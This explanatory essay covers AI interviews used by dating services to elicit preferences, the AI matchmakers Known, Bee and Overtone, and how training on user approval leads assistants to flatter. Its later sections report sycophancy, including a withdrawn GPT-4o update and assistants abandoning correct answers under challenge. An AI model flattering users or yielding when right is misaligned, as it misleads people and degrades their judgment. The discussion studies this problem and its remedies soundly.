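A service can't learn much about one member's taste from reports on a few dozen dates, but it could also learn by talking to her. Software built on a large language model can interview members, ask follow-up questions and summarise the answers. These conversations can make members' stated preferences clearer and more complete, but they probably can't reveal how a member will feel about someone she hasn't met. A model trained on users' approval may also learn to flatter them.

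### How a language model asks about preferences

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people about what they wanted. They call this approach generative active task elicitation. It aims to predict a person's decisions as well as possible for the time and effort she has to spend. They tried three kinds of question:

- **Yes-or-no questions**, such as whether she enjoys articles about health.
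- **Open questions**, such as which hobbies she enjoys and why.
- **Made-up cases**, such as whether she would read an article on fusion cuisine that the model has just invented.

The model can tailor each question to the answers so far. Someone who says he likes articles about tennis might follow the professional circuit or want to improve his own serve. A follow-up question can settle which, while a checkbox marked "tennis" would record the same answer in both cases.

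The service also has to record what it learns. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes simple instructions for a model to ask one question per turn and then write a profile. Each entry in the profile has a name, a description, a value from 1 to 5, and whatever the user said to support it. The model leaves out anything the user has no strong preference about.

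The best next question is the one whose answer is most likely to improve the recommendation. Suppose a service could introduce Joan to Ben, who smokes, or Carl, who doesn't. A date with Carl would be worth 5 points to her. A date with Ben would be worth 7 if smoking doesn't bother her and 2 if it does, and the service thinks the two are equally likely. Without asking, it should choose Carl, because Ben's average is only 4.5. If it asks about smoking, it can choose Ben when she doesn't mind and Carl when she does, for an average of 6, so the question is worth one point. Asking whether she likes dogs would be worth nothing if neither man has one, however unsure the service is of her answer.

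GPT-4 made no explicit calculation of this kind in the 2023 study. The researchers just told it to ask informative questions that were easy to answer.

### Testing AI interviews

Li and colleagues recruited 388 people and gave each five minutes to explain their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some people talked to GPT-4, others wrote a paragraph, and for the articles some labelled examples instead. Each person then answered new questions on the subject, and GPT-4 predicted the answers. When it gave an 80% chance that someone would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 if she did and 0.2 if she didn't.

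The interviews gave better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better on every subject, although the result for stealing bread could have been due to chance. For articles, open questions did significantly better than having people label examples. Participants generally found an interview no more tiring than writing a paragraph, and often less tiring.

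The gains are modest, and each method had only 20 to 30 participants per subject. The study tested whether people's answers predicted their later answers, not whether they enjoyed the articles the model would have chosen. A dating service could pass the same test by predicting that Joan would say no to a man of 46, even if she would have liked him.

The best way to ask may also change during a conversation. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), participants chose between possible replies from a recommender. Early on, they mostly preferred questions about attributes, such as a film's genre, to questions about particular items. No single way of asking was enough for the whole conversation. These choices show which questions people liked, which may not be the questions that reveal the most about their preferences.

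A direct test for dating would randomly assign new members to an interview, a form or a system that learned only from their swipes, then ask them privately how much they liked the people they met. No dating company appears to have published such a test.

### The AI matchmakers of 2026

Known, the start-up that charges $15 a date, interviews new members by voice for about 15 minutes. The founders wrote the questions with psychologists, according to The Star (2025), a Malaysian newspaper. Known proposes one person at a time, explains why the two might suit each other, and withholds photographs until later, according to KTVU's *2 Stanford dropouts raise $10M to change the online dating world*.

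Bumble's AI assistant, Bee, works similarly. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, reports that members who opt in talk to Bee by text or voice, and that when it finds a match, both people receive a summary of why they are compatible. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, lists the subjects Bee is meant to cover.

Justin McLeod, the founder of Hinge, is building Overtone, a service that will use spoken interviews to make a small number of introductions. Hindustan Times' *‘No profiles, no swiping’* reported in July 2026 that he had raised $18 million, partly from Match Group, and planned to launch in a few places later that year. DatingNews (2026), a trade site, complained that it still wasn't clear what Overtone was.

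| Service | What it asks about | What else it uses | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Upbringing, personality, education, past relationships, and how serious a relationship the person wants | Feedback after each date | The company's figure for how often users agree to dates |
| Bee | Values, relationship goals, communication style, lifestyle and dating intentions | Possibly anonymous feedback from earlier matches, in a later version | None |
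| Overtone | Few details announced | Recordings of users | None |

Tinder may also learn from things people never tell it. The L.A. Times reported that Tinder had experimented with using AI to analyse the photographs on a user's phone. Its AI feature Chemistry was running in Australia and New Zealand by July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Cheat code*. Joan's photographs might show that she spends most weekends indoors, even though she wrote on the sign-up form that she loves the outdoors. This is evidence of how she lives, but not necessarily that she wants a partner who lives the same way.

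None of these companies has shown that its interviews or its AI lead to better relationships. Celeste Amadon, Known's chief executive, told KTVU that users say yes to dates 50% of the time, whereas on traditional apps the chance of going on a date with a match is about 1 in 30. These figures measure different things, because a match on Tinder means that two people have swiped right, which takes almost no effort, while a match on Known is a proposal the company has chosen and explained. People may also accept more readily when they have only one proposal to consider.

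The claim that half of users say yes is also unclear. If each person in a pair agrees half the time, independently of the other, both will agree to only a quarter of the dates. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, describes the claim as half of matches leading to an agreed date, which would be twice as many. Neither figure measures whether people enjoyed their dates. The founders have heard from some couples who met through Known and are still together, but with about 7,000 people in the trial, a few such couples would be likely even if Known had matched people at random.

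Known's explanations make its acceptance rate harder to interpret. A persuasive explanation could encourage people to accept a match, just as OkCupid's false match scores encouraged its users. Known would need to give some pairs a neutral introduction to find out how much of the rate comes from better matching.

Match Group (2026), which owns Tinder, announced that the app's daily users had grown year on year in September for the first time in three and a half years. The company's finance chief attributed this largely to better algorithms, which use AI to identify more compatible users, according to CNA's *Tinder's US daily active users return to growth in October*. But daily use measures engagement, and it would also rise if people kept searching for longer without finding anyone.

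### What a conversation can repair

An interview is most useful when Joan knows what she wants but had no good way to say it on the form. If she asks for an "ambitious" man, the software can ask whether she would mind if he worked every weekend. If she says she doesn't want children, it can ask whether she means never or not yet. A form could include both questions, but everyone would then have to answer hundreds of others too.

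An interviewer can also ask about recent events instead of general traits. In Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026), a matchmaker called Joey asked the reporter what time she had woken up that day and how often she had talked with her family that week. These questions are easier to answer accurately than a request to rate the importance of family from 1 to 10. One week may be unusual, though, and someone who rarely calls her parents might still want a partner who is close to his.

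Made-up cases can reveal conflicts between preferences. In the study by Li and colleagues, one participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. He had no objection to .edu but had forgotten about it when he wrote the rule. Joan's age limit could be a similar mistake, and asking her about a divorced 46-year-old electrician who shared her religion might reveal it.

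But she would still be imagining the electrician, so her answer wouldn't show whether she would be attracted to him. More questions can't reveal what she doesn't know. Repeatedly asking her why might even make things worse, because people readily give detailed reasons for choices they never made. The resulting profile could be longer and more convincing than a form without being any more accurate.

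Attraction specific to a pair is even harder to predict, since the speed-dating students' questionnaires predicted almost none of it. An AI interview might produce better answers to similar questions, but there is little reason to think wording was the main problem. McLeod seems to accept this. In a post that StartupCafe's *Fondatorul aplicației Hinge construiește un serviciu cu inteligență artificială pentru dating* quotes in Romanian, he wrote that nobody can fully predict instinct and attraction, and that connection happens only face to face.

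A spoken interview may be most useful for recording how people sound. Knot.Dating, an Indian service, told Hindustan Times that it pays attention to how fast people speak and in what tone. Software might learn from recordings which voices and manners go well together. It would then be predicting from Joan's behaviour, and her description of her ideal man might hardly matter. This remains a hypothesis until someone tests it on strangers who then meet.

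Another Indian service, Flutrr, has AI versions of its members chat with each other before the members do. Shang and colleagues tested a similar idea with simulated dates, which did about as well as ordinary regression.

### Leading questions and AI-written profiles

A form asks everyone the same question, but an interviewer can suggest the answer. Suppose the software says Joan seems to value stability, and she agrees out of politeness. It then records stability as important and asks more about it, and her answers seem to confirm it. When one Known user, a divorced woman of 36, said she wanted a serious relationship, the AI replied, "Yea, you're not here to waste time." This may have put her at ease, but it also added a motive she hadn't mentioned.

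To check whether talking to the model had changed people's preferences, Li and colleagues compared the people it had interviewed with those who had only written a paragraph. About the same proportion of each group answered yes to each test question. That is reassuring for short conversations about articles and email addresses. But comparing groups would miss shifts in opposite directions, such as some people becoming more interested in health articles and others less. People may also be easier to influence when the subject is their own personality.

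Keeping users' words beside each entry in their profiles would help, because Joan could see that "values stability" rested on a single "yes" and delete the entry. The service could also ask her the question again a week later in neutral terms.

AI can also make the other person's profile less informative. Facebook Dating lets users have AI write their introductions. Suppose 30% of men on a service read novels, and 90% of these readers and 20% of the other men mention books in their profiles. A man who mentions books then has a 66% chance of being a reader. If a writing tool suggests mentioning books to everyone and 70% of the non-readers accept, that chance falls to 36%, and Joan learns almost nothing from the mention.

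People exaggerated before they had AI to help them. Maia Haworth, a Hinge user quoted in Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026), went on a date with a man who turned out to be unemployed and shorter than his profile claimed. She now doubts whether men who list books and museums really like them. Amadon says people answer more freely when they speak than when they type, so a voice interview might be more candid, but someone who wants to impress can still exaggerate aloud.

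Hinge's Friend's Take feature lets a user ask friends to describe him. He can invite up to ten other users, and Hinge displays up to three of their contributions. He approves each one before anyone else sees it, whereas in the experiment on predicting how a speed date would feel, the helpful reports came from women who had dated the same man, and he couldn't veto them.

### How ratings can teach an assistant to flatter

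Urvashi Gormat, a 23-year-old in Bengaluru, told Hindustan Times that her AI matchmaker "really gets me". It had suggested more than 30 men who matched everything on her list, but she hadn't found a partner among them. People can apparently feel understood and still get poor recommendations, which is a problem for any company that judges its assistant by how much people like talking to it.

General-purpose AI assistants have the same difficulty. Developers want them to be helpful, but helpfulness is hard to measure, so they use people's approval as a proxy. A common method has three steps:

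1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to predict those choices.
3. They train the assistant to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

If raters tend to choose answers that agree with them, the assistant can learn sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and flattering them when it would be more useful not to. A slight tendency among raters can become a strong one in the assistant. In the standard mathematical treatment, the second and third steps work like this:

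odds that raters choose A over B = e^(score of A − score of B)

new odds of giving A = old odds × e^((score of A − score of B) / k)

Here k is the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agreeable answer and a blunt one are equally accurate, and raters choose the agreeable one 55 times out of 100. The agreeable answer then scores about 0.2 higher. If the assistant originally gave the two answers equally often and k is 0.1, it will give the agreeable answer 88% of the time after training. Raters mark down mistakes they recognise, so the danger is greatest when they can't check whether the answer is right.

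The size of the real tendency is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human ratings and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, the difference varied between collections, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. So raters don't uniformly favor flattery, and they sometimes prefer agreement because it is correct.

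OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### Do people prefer answers that serve them worse?

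In an international survey by Coelho and Hale about what people want from AI, respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. People's preferences look different once they have talked to an AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

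*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) also found that people clearly preferred AI that validated them, although it could harm their judgment. According to the research review in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), it made people in personal conflicts more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This is a particular worry for dating assistants such as Joey, whose makers want it to become a "wingman" that gives advice and pep talks while users are dating. If Joan complains to it about a small quarrel with the electrician, she may prefer to hear that he was in the wrong, and she may then be less likely to call him.

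The same review describes an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help could stop people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. But sycophancy doesn't always do measurable harm. Naveed and Fain gave the same model different instructions and had about 200 people discuss policy with it and another 200 use its feedback to improve their emails. They found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or in how good the final emails were.

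Those who think people really want flattery could point to such results. If Joan gets equally good help and a more pleasant conversation, she has lost nothing. But the emails were simple complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, which gave users few beliefs to get wrong. In the other experiments, the harm appeared when people needed someone to contradict them.

Unlike a click, a rating is a considered answer to a direct question, but ratings still led these assistants to favor pleasing answers over true ones. "I want the truth" and "I liked that answer" are both stated preferences, and they conflict. Asking people more often won't fix this if the question is always whether they liked the answer.

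### Remedies for sycophancy

Naveed and Fain list several ways researchers have tried to reduce sycophancy, including further training and adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs. The simplest is to tell the model to put accuracy before agreement, which they tested on GPT-5.4-mini. In the first test below, users stated a view and asked a question about it. In the second, they repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions.

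| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Correct after the user challenged it |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The instruction worked, but people rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any other, although the researchers had told it to remain respectful. They also trusted it less than the version with no special instructions. A company that chose between these two versions by user ratings would pick the one with no special instructions, which gave in more often when it was right.

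It would have no such reason to make the assistant even more flattering, because neither the version instructed to be mildly sycophantic nor the one instructed to be extremely sycophantic got significantly better ratings than the version with no instructions. Approval may therefore stop rising once an assistant is agreeable enough, at least within one session.

People might accept accuracy more readily from a gentler assistant. They liked the mildly sycophantic version more than the accurate one, but its instructions also discouraged direct criticism, so the experiment can't show whether they were responding to its tone or to what it left out. Developers could test this with an assistant that warmly acknowledges the user's view but holds its position unless they offer a new reason.

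Developers could also change what the ratings reward. Studies find that people often prefer agreement when it is appropriate, which suggests that penalising all agreement would be a mistake, since contradicting a correct user is no more helpful than flattering a mistaken one. It would be better to reward agreement only when the user's claim is sound, which is feasible for facts that someone can check. But when Joan asks whether she was right to be angry with the electrician, the developer has no correct answer to compare the response with, and may have to ask her a month later whether the advice helped.
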